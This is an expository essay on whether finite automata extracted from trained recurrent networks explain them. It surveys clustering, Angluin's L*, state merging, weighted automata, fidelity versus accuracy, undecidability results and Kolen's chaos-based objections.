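# Finite automata as explanations of neural networks: the case for and against

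## What a finite automaton is, and when it would explain a network

A finite automaton is a mathematical model of a very simple computer. It has a fixed, finite set of states and is in one of them at a time. It reads a string of symbols from left to right, and after each symbol a fixed rule determines its next state, which may be the same as the current one. Linguists, biologists and electrical engineers use finite automata mostly because a person can draw one as a diagram and trace its steps by hand.

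A neural network is much harder to read than a finite automaton. Nobody writes down its rules. Its behaviour depends on many numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to recover rules from networks that process sequences. They use a procedure called extraction, which takes a trained network and returns an automaton meant to describe it. The link between the two kinds of machine is older. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trace it to a chapter of a 1967 book by Marvin Minsky in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. Whether the extracted automaton describes the network is in dispute, and much of the dispute is about what counts as a state.

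### States and histories

Formally, a finite automaton (DFA, for deterministic finite automaton) consists of five things:

- a finite set of states, Q;
- an alphabet, Σ, which is a finite set of symbols;
- a transition function, δ, which gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol;
- a start state, q₀;
- a set of accepting states, F, drawn from Q.

The automaton accepts a string if it starts in q₀, applies δ once per symbol, and finishes in a state in F. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise in this way. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) also define nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next moves. These recognise exactly the same languages as automata restricted to one next state.

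The standard small example is parity, meaning whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. A finite automaton can compute it with two states.

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | stay in even | go to odd | 0 |
| odd (accepting) | stay in odd | go to even | 1 |

On the input 1011, the automaton starts in "even", moves to "odd" at the first 1, stays there at the 0, returns to "even" at the second 1 and ends in "odd" at the third. It outputs 1, which is correct because the string contains an odd number of ones. It would need no more memory to process a string of a million symbols.

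In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed that two different histories can share a state if and only if every possible continuation gets the same output after both. The histories 1 and 0111 can share a state because appending the same string to each always gives two results with the same parity. The histories 1 and 11 need different states because their parities differ even with nothing appended. The infinitely many strings of zeros and ones therefore fall into two groups, so the parity automaton has two states.

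The Myhill–Nerode theorem generalises this. A language is regular exactly when the number of such groups is finite, and the smallest automaton for the language has that many states. This automaton is unique apart from the names of its states. So if a network's behaviour is regular, two researchers who each extract an automaton from it perfectly must arrive at the same diagram once they have removed duplicate states. But the criterion depends only on histories, continuations and outputs. It would give the same two states for a neural network, a relay circuit or a clerk with a pencil, without showing how any of them works.

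### Where a finite list runs out

No finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses at every nesting depth. The string `(()())` is balanced and `(()` is not. Of the histories `(`, `((` and `(((`, the continuation `)` completes only the first, `))` only the second, and `)))` only the third. Each depth therefore needs its own state, and depth has no upper limit. Capping the depth makes the language regular, but a higher cap requires more states. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) contains diagrams of a finite automaton that handles nesting only up to depth 4 and a machine that handles every depth.

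That more powerful machine is a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. The stack is a pile of symbols that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. The machine adds a marker for every opening parenthesis, removes one for every closing parenthesis, and accepts if the stack is empty at the end. Its next move depends on its current state, the incoming symbol and the top of the stack. It has finitely many states, but because the stack can grow as long as the input requires, it has infinitely many configurations (a state together with the contents of the stack), as Cotterell and colleagues point out. Its rules still fit on a few lines. A network whose memory grows with its input may therefore have a short explanation, but not as a finite automaton.

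A probabilistic automaton draws its next state from a probability distribution. In the version that Cotterell and colleagues use to model language, each transition out of a state has a symbol and a probability. The probabilities of all the transitions out of a state, plus the probability of stopping there, add up to one.

### What a network carries from one symbol to the next

On paper a recurrent neural network looks very like an automaton. It carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and at each step it computes a new vector from the old one and the incoming symbol:

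hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the symbol at step t and hₜ is the hidden state after the network reads it. A second function turns hₜ into an output. In the simplest design, the Elman network, f multiplies the previous hidden state by one matrix of learned weights and a vector representing the symbol by another. It then adds the two results and a constant vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry. The function f corresponds to δ, and the hidden state corresponds to the automaton's state.

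The automaton's set of states, Q, is finite, whereas the hidden state can be any point in a space of perhaps a hundred dimensions. A real computer stores each number in finitely many bits, so the hidden state also has finitely many possible values. But a hundred 32-bit numbers allow up to 2³²⁰⁰ combinations, and a table that long would not explain the network. The claim worth debating is that a short list of automaton states accounts for how the network behaves across all those values.

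In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) train recurrent networks on parity and convert them to automata in a very literal way. They treat the hidden state after each input sequence as an automaton state, and draw an arrow from one state to another wherever a further symbol takes the network between them. When two sequences lead to the same vector, they count them as one state. This is safe because the network will respond identically to the same further input after either sequence. If enough sequences share vectors, every arrow leads to a state already in the diagram, so the diagram is finite.

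An LSTM (long short-term memory network, a common kind of recurrent network) complicates the picture by carrying a second vector, the cell state cₜ:

cₜ = forgetₜ · cₜ₋₁ + inputₜ · candidateₜ

hₜ = outputₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The forget, input and output terms are gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the previous hidden state and the current symbol. They set how much of the old cell state is kept, how much new material (the candidate) is added, and how much of the result passes to the hidden state. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the hidden state stays within fixed limits. The cell state has no such limits, and when the forget and input gates are near 1 it can increase by a constant amount at every step, so the network can use it to keep a count.

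Transformers, the architecture behind most modern language models, have no running summary of this sort. As Cotterell and colleagues explain, a recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into one vector of fixed size, which gets harder as the text gets longer. A transformer instead keeps a separate encoding for every token (a symbol or piece of text). It computes the encoding at position t using attention, an operation that looks back over all the tokens up to that point and weights them by relevance. It does not compute hₜ from hₜ₋₁ as a recurrent network does, and the number of encodings grows with the input. If a transformer does run something like an automaton, it is not obvious where its states are.

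### Right about the task, wrong about the network

An extracted automaton can be good or bad in several ways, and the literature has often run them together. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, separated two of them. Write A(x) for the automaton's answer on input x, N(x) for the network's answer and T(x) for the correct one. Then, over a set of test inputs,

fidelity = 1 − P(A(x) ≠ N(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(A(x) ≠ T(x))

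Fidelity measures how often the automaton agrees with the network, and accuracy measures how often it gives the correct answer for the task. When the network gets an input wrong, an automaton that copies the mistake loses accuracy, while one that gives the right answer loses fidelity. Zhou concluded that researchers were using one name for two different goals. Someone who wants an accurate and readable classifier can ignore fidelity and may treat the network only as a means of producing that classifier. But if the goal is to learn how the network works, a researcher should ignore accuracy, and has reason to worry if the extracted rules do better than the network.

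Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages over 0 and 1 that have long been a standard test in this field. In the third grammar, an odd number of consecutive ones must always be followed by an even number of consecutive zeros. After ten passes through the training data, a network trained on this grammar classified 99 per cent of short test strings (3 to 15 symbols) correctly. On strings of 200 symbols, its accuracy was 9.1 per cent, far worse than tossing a coin. The automaton extracted from this network classified all the long strings correctly.

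Since the automaton is always right, it agrees with the network exactly when the network is right. Its fidelity on the long strings is therefore also 9.1 per cent. Anyone who used it to predict the network's answers on those strings would have expected them all to be correct and been wrong about ten times in eleven. The automaton also didn't reflect how well the network had learned. Across seven networks trained for between 10 and 70 passes, accuracy on long strings ranged from 9.1 to 100 per cent, but the automaton was perfect every time.

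The extraction method probably explains part of this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues grouped the hidden states into clusters, counted which cluster followed which on each symbol, and kept only the most frequent transition. An error that builds up slowly over 200 steps could easily not show up in such a table. They welcome the result as a possible route to better handling of long sequences, and it is good news for the first of Zhou's two goals.

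Fidelity in Zhou's sense is behavioural: it compares outputs and never looks inside. Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger demand, that the automaton's states and transitions correspond to what happens within the network as it runs. For a recurrent network one can try to state this as a map φ from hidden states to automaton states that respects the transitions:

φ(f(h, x)) = δ(φ(h), x)

In words, updating the network and then mapping its hidden state to an automaton state gives the same result as mapping first and then updating the automaton. But the existence of such a map is weak evidence that the automaton explains the network. If a network gives the right parity for every string of every length, a map must exist, because we can assign each hidden state the network reaches to the Myhill-Nerode group of the histories that lead there. The claim is more informative if the map is simple,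 for instance if all the hidden states that count as "odd" lie in one region. It is more informative still if moving the network from one region to another changes its later outputs as the automaton predicts.

Suppose a network solves parity by keeping a running total of the 1s and checking whether the total is even. On short strings its outputs match those of the two-state automaton, but its total grows with each 1, while the automaton only switches between its two states. Eventually the total becomes too large for the network to store precisely, and from then on the automaton predicts correct answers that the network does not give. The mechanism therefore matters in practice even when the outputs match, because agreement on tested strings does not by itself guarantee agreement on others.

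A trained network can also fall somewhere in between. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton with far more than two states from a 100-unit network trained on parity. Many of the states were redundant, and a standard minimisation algorithm reduced the automaton to the two-state machine. That machine reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, but it leaves out the network's several interchangeable versions of "even" and "odd". This omission is harmless when predicting outputs but serious when comparing the internals of two networks.

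### Why anyone wants such a summary

The hope is for machines that mimic the network "while being more intelligible", as Jacobsson (2006) put it in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. One use is inspecting models in fields where they need validation before anyone relies on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention credit scoring and medical diagnosis.

Finite automata are also easier to verify than recurrent networks. Searching an automaton's finite diagram shows whether it ever accepts a forbidden kind of string, and a routine procedure decides whether two automata agree on all inputs. Cotterell and colleagues present a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent language models, whether the two define the same model. An automaton also yields a prediction for inputs of any length. But a guarantee about the automaton applies to the network only to the extent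 that the two agree.

An automaton can also be too complex to understand directly, which is the starting point of *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026).

### Three views

One view is that finite automata describe trained networks, at least recurrent ones on regular tasks. Van Rossem and Saxe propose a mechanism. During training, the hidden states for different histories merged only when those histories led to the same outputs for every continuation. Ordinary training thus applied Myhill and Nerode's criterion, although nobody had built it in. Van Rossem and Saxe add that their account fits transformers less well.

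Opponents reply that the automaton is not in the network. Kolen argued in 1994 that hidden states which begin close together can move apart exponentially fast, so any division of them into regions may group states that later behave differently. The extracted machine's transitions then seem random, although the network is deterministic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues set out to answer this objection. Other critics point to tasks such as matching nested parentheses, where memory must grow with the input, or suspect that the tidy diagram is a product of the extraction method.

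In the remaining view, the finite machine is the process that generates the data, and its current state is hidden. The best possible predictor keeps a probability distribution over the machine's states and updates it after each symbol. This distribution is called a belief state. Because probabilities vary continuously, belief states can fill a continuous space even when the machine has only three or four states. On this view, a network trained to predict the sequence would track the machine by moving through that continuous space, and would not need to settle into finitely many states of its own.

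## The case for: automata can be read out of trained networks

If training pushes a network to distinguish only the histories that Myhill and Nerode's criterion separates, its hidden states should form clusters, with at least one for each state of the minimal automaton. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, calls this the "clustering hypothesis". A researcher who finds the clusters and tracks how the network moves between them can then draw the automaton's diagram.

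In 1989 Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland found such groups in an Elman network that had learned a regular language. The groups resembled an automaton for the language, though not always the smallest one, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav recount in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (2022). In 1992 Giles and colleagues extracted automata by dividing up the space of hidden states, an approach that Omlin and Giles developed in 1996. They assumed that a small change in the current hidden state causes only a small change in the next one, which would make it safe to treat neighbouring hidden states as one. Kolen disputed this assumption.

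Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) later made the stronger claim, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, that every state in their extracted automata is "justified by concrete input to the network". If so, a large automaton is evidence of a complicated network rather than a flaw in the extraction method.

Much of the evidence comes from the seven Tomita grammars, which date from 1982.

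| Grammar | Strings in the language | States in the minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only ones | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of ones followed later by an odd run of zeros | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of zeros and an even number of ones | 4 |
| 6 | zeros minus ones is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | a block of zeros, then ones, then zeros, then ones (any block may be empty) | 5 |

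Five of these counts include a rejecting state that the automaton can never leave, which some papers omit. The languages are tiny, so any good method should handle them, and success on them proves little.

### Grouping the hidden states

The oldest family of methods looks for the groups directly. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, describe a typical version, which they use as a baseline:

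1. Run the trained network on a set of strings. Record the hidden state after every prefix (the first symbol, the first two symbols, and so on) and whether that prefix belongs to the language.
2. Sort the recorded vectors into k groups with k-means, an algorithm that places k centre points and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Each group becomes an automaton state.
3. Make the group that contains the network's initial hidden state the start state.
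4. Make a group accepting if most of its vectors come from prefixes in the language.
5. For each group and each symbol, see where the network goes from the vectors in that group, and draw an arrow to the most common destination.
6. Minimise the result.

The fifth step can run into a conflict. Suppose a group contains 100 hidden states, and on reading a 1 the network moves from 90 of them into group B and from the other 10 into group C. A finite automaton allows only one arrow from each group for each input symbol. The majority vote sends the arrow to B, so the automaton may give wrong answers for the histories that led to the other 10 states. Omlin and Giles used a quicker rule, following a single hidden state from each group and giving the whole group its destination. Under both rules the diagram doesn't show the conflict, although the conflict may well mean that the group mixes histories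 the network treats differently. Later methods differ mainly in how they handle these conflicts.

Omlin and Giles also formed their groups differently, by cutting each dimension of the hidden state into q equal intervals. This divides the space into qᵈ boxes for a network with d units. With q = 2, the eight units of their original networks give 256 boxes, and 50 units give about 10¹⁵. K-means avoids this growth, but researchers have to choose k beforehand. They usually try several values and keep the automaton that scores best.

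Using k-means with k = 20, Merrill and Tsilivis extracted perfect automata for the first six Tomita grammars. Their automaton for the seventh classified 57 per cent of test strings correctly, which is hardly better than guessing.

### Learning by asking questions

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a regular language from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which the automaton fails. Weiss and colleagues used a trained network to answer the queries. Membership queries are then trivial to answer by running the network on the string.

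L* stores the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a history and each column for a continuation, and the entry is 1 if the network accepts the history followed by the continuation. This makes the table a finite version of the Myhill–Nerode test. Histories whose rows differ need different states, while histories whose rows match share a state until a new column separates them.

For a network that computes parity correctly, accepting strings with an odd number of ones, L* starts with the empty history, written ε, and a single column for the empty continuation. The network rejects ε, so the entry is 0. To find out where each symbol leads, L* then queries the network on the strings 0 and 1. The row for 0 matches the row for ε, but the row for 1 does not, so the arrow for 1 leads to a state not yet on the list. In Angluin's terms, the table is not closed. L* therefore adds the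 history 1 as a second state and queries the network on its two extensions, 10 and 11.

| History | Entry under the empty continuation | What L* reads from it |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | first state, "even" |
| 1 | 1 | second state, "odd"; "even" goes to "odd" on a 1 |
| 0 | 0 | "even" stays in "even" on a 0 |
| 10 | 1 | "odd" stays in "odd" on a 0 |
| 11 | 0 | "odd" goes to "even" on a 1 |

Every extension now matches one of the two states, so the table is closed. Five membership queries have produced the two-state parity automaton.

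Most languages need more than one column. In the fourth Tomita grammar, which forbids 000, the strings ε, 0 and 1 are all in the language, so the table closes with a single state and L* proposes an automaton that accepts everything. L* can improve on this only if the equivalence query returns a counterexample. Given 000, it adds a continuation such as 00 as a new column. The history 0 followed by 00 makes a forbidden string and ε followed by 00 does not, so the two histories belong to different states.

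Equivalence queries are the hard part because the network has no state diagram to compare with the proposed one. Weiss and colleagues build a rough diagram as they go, which they call an abstraction of the network. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, treat each region as a state, and find its transitions by following a single hidden state from it, as Omlin and Giles did. They start with one region covering the whole space, then explore the abstraction and the proposed automaton together, feeding the same symbols to both.

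Eventually, two histories fall in the same region even though the proposed automaton puts them in different states. Because L* proposes only minimal automata, there must be a continuation that, when added to both histories, makes the automaton accept one and reject the other. The procedure resolves the conflict by running the network on both extended strings, rather than by majority vote. If the network and the automaton classify either string differently, that string is a counterexample for L*. If they agree on both, the region was too coarse, and the procedure splits it in two with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two sets of points.

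A counterexample found in this way is always genuine, because the procedure has checked it against the network. A "yes" is less reliable, because early on a crude abstraction and a crude proposal can agree with each other and both be wrong. To guard against this, the procedure makes its first split of the space along ten dimensions at once, and in many of the experiments it also tried 100 short random strings before accepting a proposal. When Weiss and colleagues removed these precautions, 500-unit LSTMs trained on ten-state languages yielded automata with fewer than two states on average, which agreed with the networks on about 55 per cent of strings.

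With the precautions in place, the method recovered each of the seven Tomita grammars in under a second from a 50-unit GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, without a separate cell state). Plain random sampling in place of the abstraction also recovered all seven, in about ten seconds each, which confirms that the benchmark is easy.

A harder test used 30 randomly generated languages with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five symbols. Weiss and colleagues trained 180 two-layer networks on them and compared three extraction methods on the same networks. These are the averages for 500-unit networks on the ten-state languages:

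| Network | Method | States in the automaton | Fidelity on strings of 1,000 symbols | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | equal intervals, q = 2 | 64,720 (incomplete) | no string covered | 503 |
| LSTM | k-means | 11.6 | 89% | 251 |
| LSTM | L* | 10.0 | 100% | 16 |
| GRU | equal intervals, q = 2 | 82,378 (incomplete) | no string covered | 502 |
| GRU | k-means | 10.0 | 98% | 93 |
| GRU | L* | 10.0 | 100% | 12 |

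K-means did markedly worse on LSTMs than on GRUs, and Weiss and colleagues do not explain why. On the same ten-state languages, 50-unit LSTMs reached only 91 per cent accuracy on their test sets. The automata that L* extracted from them averaged 68 states and matched them on 88 per cent of the longest strings. So L* returns a small and very accurate automaton when a network has learned a small language well, but if the network has learned badly, the automaton is large and matches it less closely.

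Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, keep L* but simplify the splitting. Given two hidden states h₁ and h₂ that belong in different regions, they cut the space with the flat boundary halfway between them:

z = h₂ − h₁, m = (h₁ + h₂)/2, boundary: z · (x − m) = 0

The sign of the left-hand side determines which of the two regions a hidden state belongs to. This takes a few arithmetic operations, whereas a support vector machine has to be fitted. The reduction in total extraction time was statistically significant for LSTMs (p = 0.004) and marginally so for GRUs (p = 0.046). Starting from k-means groups instead of a single region was no faster.

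They tested the method on the Tomita grammars and 20 other regular languages, using 16-unit networks and a limit of ten seconds. The automaton matched the network on all test strings, to two decimal places, for 25 of 27 LSTMs and 23 of 27 GRUs. Some of the matched networks had not learned their language. On the fifth Tomita grammar, the LSTM and the GRU each scored 83 per cent accuracy, and only half the strings they accepted were in the language. A rule that accepts every string of even length would get exactly these scores, so the networks may have learned only that rule. The extracted automata made the same errors, as they should if they describe the networks accurately.

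The worst result came from the language in which the fifth symbol from the end is a 1. The LSTM was 99 per cent accurate, but the automaton agreed with it on only 68 per cent of strings. A finite automaton needs 32 states to recognise this language, because it has to remember the last five symbols, and the extraction ran out of time when its automaton had 28. For the languages where the automaton did match the LSTM closely, the test strings had at most 15 symbols and the equivalence check used strings from the same range, so the match is weak evidence that the two would agree on longer inputs.

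### Errors that the test sets missed

The majority vote in clustering can average out a network's errors, as it probably did for the network in section 1 that was wrong on nine out of ten long strings. L* has been a good tool for finding such errors because one confirmed disagreement is enough to change the automaton.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, which consist of a name starting with a letter, an @ sign, a domain and an ending such as .com or .net. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, extracting an automaton from the network turned up strings that the network wrongly accepted, including 25.net and 5x.nem, neither of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

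The extraction failed as a summary of that network, though. L* ran out of time while refining an automaton with 134 states, whose classifications of the training set were close to random. K-means returned an automaton that rejected everything. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

They also trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, using more than 44,000 strings nested up to 11 deep. No finite automaton recognises this language, but L* produced a series of approximations, each correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. The abstraction found these counterexamples in 1 to 14 seconds each and reached depth 8 for both networks. Random strings are almost never both balanced and deeply nested, so random sampling reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM.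 Near the end of the GRU's extraction, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though the network had scored perfectly in training.

Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores on large test sets. This may be the most practical result in the literature for people who use networks, and it holds whether or not the automaton resembles anything inside the network.

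### Merging a tree of histories

Merrill and Tsilivis instead use a fixed set of strings and no equivalence queries. They first build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix of every string. For a network trained on repetitions of ab, the single string ab gives a tree with three states, one each for the empty string, a, and ab. This tree accepts only the empty string and ab, so it does not generalise to longer repetitions.

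They then merge two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and if the two hidden states satisfy

cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) > 1 − κ

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and κ is a small tolerance. In the example, the network accepts both the empty string and ab. If their hidden states point in nearly the same direction, the two states are merged, and the arrow for b leads back to the start. That loop lets the automaton accept abab, ababab and every longer repetition, although the data contained only ab.

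A merged state inherits the arrows of both original states, so it can have two arrows for the same symbol. Merrill and Tsilivis keep both arrows, which makes the automaton nondeterministic. A nondeterministic automaton always has a deterministic equivalent. Merrill and Tsilivis minimise the final version.

They justify the rule by what happens in a saturated network. The function tanh flattens out near −1 and 1, so when the weights are very large, almost every entry of the hidden state sits close to one of those two values. In the limit a network with d units has at most 2ᵈ hidden states and simply is a finite automaton. Suppose that each hidden state, scaled to length 1, lies within a distance ε of its saturated version. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that two hidden states passing the cosine test have the same saturated version if

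2ε + √(2κ) < 2/√d

The experiments used networks with 100 units and κ = 0.01, so the guarantee requires ε below about 0.03. The researchers did not measure saturation to set κ, because a very small κ followed by minimisation worked well enough. The theorem therefore explains why the method might work, but the evidence that it does is experimental.

That evidence comes from Elman networks that had learned the Tomita grammars perfectly. Merging recovered the correct automaton for the first six grammars in all five runs, using a tree built from 300 strings of ten symbols. For the seventh, it found the exact automaton in three of the five runs and averaged 99.6 per cent fidelity. The test strings ran to 50 symbols. Extraction needed fewer strings when training had continued after the network was perfect.

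The tolerance κ matters a good deal. On the second grammar, κ = 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepts only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the automaton was correct but had many duplicate states, which minimisation then removed. At least on this grammar, too strict a tolerance does less harm than too loose a one.

### Weighted automata for natural language

All these experiments used small alphabets. English has tens of thousands of words, and L* would need a row in its table for every combination of state and word. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, return to clustering and replace the vote with frequencies. When reading a word takes the network from group i to group j in 90 cases and to group k in 10, they record 0.9 and 0.1. Each word w gets a matrix E_w of such numbers, and the automaton's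 output for a text w₁…wₙ is the product

I · E_w₁ · E_w₂ · … · E_wₙ · F

where I marks the start state and F lists the average output of the network in each state. An automaton with numbers on its transitions is a weighted automaton. It can express doubt about where the network would go, and it scales to vocabularies far beyond the reach of L*.

The automaton loses some fidelity to the network, partly because Wei and colleagues cluster the network's output probabilities at each step rather than its hidden states. Two histories with the same current output then share a state even if the network will treat them differently later. For example, a sentiment classifier might be equally undecided after "the film was" and "the film was not", but respond in opposite ways to "good". Myhill and Nerode's criterion would put these histories in different states.

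Rare words are another difficulty. One news dataset in the study has a vocabulary of 20,317 words and 205,927 words of running text. Wei and colleagues estimate that the median word occurs about twice, so most entries in its matrix have no observations. They fill each gap by having the automaton behave, with some probability, as it does in states with similar outputs, and otherwise stay in its current state. To preserve more of the earlier context, they also give the automaton a fixed probability of staying in its current state whatever word comes next.

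Wei and colleagues report that these repairs make the automaton match the network more closely than earlier methods did. But the filled-in entries are guesses about the network, based on the assumption that similar states behave alike. For rare words, much of the automaton comes from that assumption. Each state is also no longer guaranteed to correspond to a concrete input.

### Why no query can settle equivalence

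Angluin proved that L* finds the minimal automaton for any regular language in polynomial time, provided that every answer it gets is correct. With a neural network, correct answers to equivalence queries aren't guaranteed. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) shows that no algorithm can guarantee them for one broad class of networks.

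They compare probabilistic automata with neural language models, which assign a probability to each string. The networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof relies on the halting problem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop.

1. Take an alphabet with the single symbol a, and an automaton with one state that at each step either emits an a or stops, with probability ½ each. It gives a string of n a's the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
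2. Take any program. An older construction by Siegelmann and Sontag gives a recurrent network that simulates the program step by step, with one unit that stays at 0 until the program halts and then becomes 1.
3. Connect the network's output to that unit so that, as long as it is 0, the network also emits an a or stops with probability ½ each. Once the unit becomes 1, the probabilities change.
4. The network and the automaton then define the same probabilities exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

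No algorithm can compute a distance between such a network and such an automaton either, because a distance of zero would mean the two are equivalent.

Marzouk and de la Higuera list the corresponding question for an ordinary finite automaton as open, where the network accepts a string if it gives the string at least some threshold probability. A result they borrow from earlier work seems to answer it, at least for unrestricted ReLU networks. No algorithm can always tell whether some string's probability exceeds the threshold, and this is nearly the same question as whether the network matches the one-state automaton that rejects every string.

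These proofs need numbers of unlimited precision. On a real computer an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but there are far too many hidden states. Even deciding whether a ReLU network and a probabilistic automaton agree on all strings up to a given length can take exponential time. If the network's probabilities add up to one over all strings, an algorithm can decide whether the largest difference between the two exceeds a chosen tolerance, by listing strings until the remaining probability is too small to matter. But this problem is NP-hard even when limited to strings up to a given length, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The hardness result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with low-precision numbers.

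Extraction can still succeed on a particular network, but every general method has to accept an automaton on incomplete evidence, whether from an abstraction, a random sample or a search cut short by a time limit. Weiss and colleagues ran into this problem with an LSTM trained on strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them. The network was correct on all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the automaton for the intended language. The search took another 85 seconds to find that the network also accepted aca11, which contains no digit above 1. After 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states and the method still had not confirmed that it matched the network. With a one-minute time limit, the method would have returned the automaton for the intended language, and the network would have appeared flawless.

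## The objection from continuous state, and the replies

The extraction methods in the last section all rely to some extent on distance, treating nearby hidden states as one automaton state at least until a conflict turns up. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that this is a mistake. For Kolen, as for Myhill and Nerode, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, regardless of how close they are. Two almost identical hidden states can lead to different outputs later.

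### Neighbours that part company

One of Kolen's small examples needs only arithmetic. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step, and drop the whole part if there is one. Write A when the number is below 1/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C when it is above 2/3. Here is what happens from two starting points that differ by a thousandth:

| Step | From 0.100 | Output | From 0.101 | Output |
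|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | A | 0.101 | A |
| 1 | 0.200 | A | 0.202 | A |
| 2 | 0.400 | B | 0.404 | B |
| 3 | 0.800 | C | 0.808 | C |
| 4 | 0.600 | B | 0.616 | B |
| 5 | 0.200 | A | 0.232 | A |
| 6 | 0.400 | B | 0.464 | B |
| 7 | 0.800 | C | 0.928 | C |
| 8 | 0.600 | B | 0.856 | C |

The gap doubles at every step, and at step 8 the outputs differ. Starting closer together only delays this, since a gap of a millionth takes about ten more steps to grow as large. Someone who saw only the letters would see A followed sometimes by A and sometimes by B, and might conclude that the system chooses at random, although its rule is deterministic.

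Kolen then showed the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three hidden units and no input, so that each hidden state depends only on the one before. The network outputs A when its first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the ball had stretched in one direction. At step 7 the points first straddled the boundary between A and B. By step 17 they were spreading out along a sheet, and by step 50 they covered the whole attractor, which is the set of hidden states where the network ends up in the long run. The largest distance between any two points grew exponentially until the size of the attractor limited it. This is sensitivity to initial conditions, one of the marks of chaos.

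Suppose a researcher treats some region of this network's hidden space as an automaton state. However small the region, the network will eventually move its points to different places and produce different outputs, with no input to explain the difference. The extracted machine then looks nondeterministic. Kolen adds that telling a nondeterministic machine with few states from a deterministic one with a great many is very hard, and probably intractable. A majority vote over the transitions would hide the problem.

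The example proves that a recurrent network can behave like this, but it is much weaker evidence about the networks that people extract automata from, because Kolen specified the weights directly and the network had no task, training or input. Spreading is also harmless if it never affects a later output, because the points in the region then all count as the same state by the definition that Kolen insists on.

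### The dot on the wheel

An obvious response is to extract a more powerful machine, such as a pushdown automaton. Kolen's second argument, from joint work with Pollack, is meant to rule this out.

A bicycle wheel with a white dot on it spins while an observer writes, at regular intervals, r if the dot is to the right of a fixed line and l if it is to the left. Kolen calls a run of r's and the run of l's that follows it a sentence. At any one speed the runs vary in length by at most one, so the wheel produces no more than three different sentences, for example rrrlll, rrrllll and rrrrlll. Pooling the sentences from wheels turning at many different speeds gives runs of any length, but the numbers of r's and l's in each sentence still differ by at most one. No finite automaton can check this, for the same reason that none can check balanced parentheses. A pushdown automaton can, so the language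 is context-free.

The observer then divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, without changing the wheels. Each sentence now has three runs of matching length. One stack can match two runs but not three, so this language is context-sensitive and needs a still more powerful machine. Kolen concludes that computational complexity is a property of how someone observes a physical system, and that it is "the researcher's bias" that makes a system equivalent to a finite automaton.

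This argument is weaker against extraction than the first. The infinite languages appear only when Kolen pools wheels with different speeds. A single wheel at a single speed produces at most three sentences when there are two regions and seven when there are three, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite set of strings. A trained network is more like one wheel than a population of them. A network that accepts or rejects strings also has its own output unit, so the researcher can't move the boundary between the two answers. Once the outputs are fixed, Myhill and Nerode's criterion determines the number of states.

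The argument does apply when outputs are graded and someone has to decide which ones count as the same. Wei and colleagues made this decision when they clustered the output probabilities of language networks. Coarser or finer clusters would have given them a different machine from the same network.

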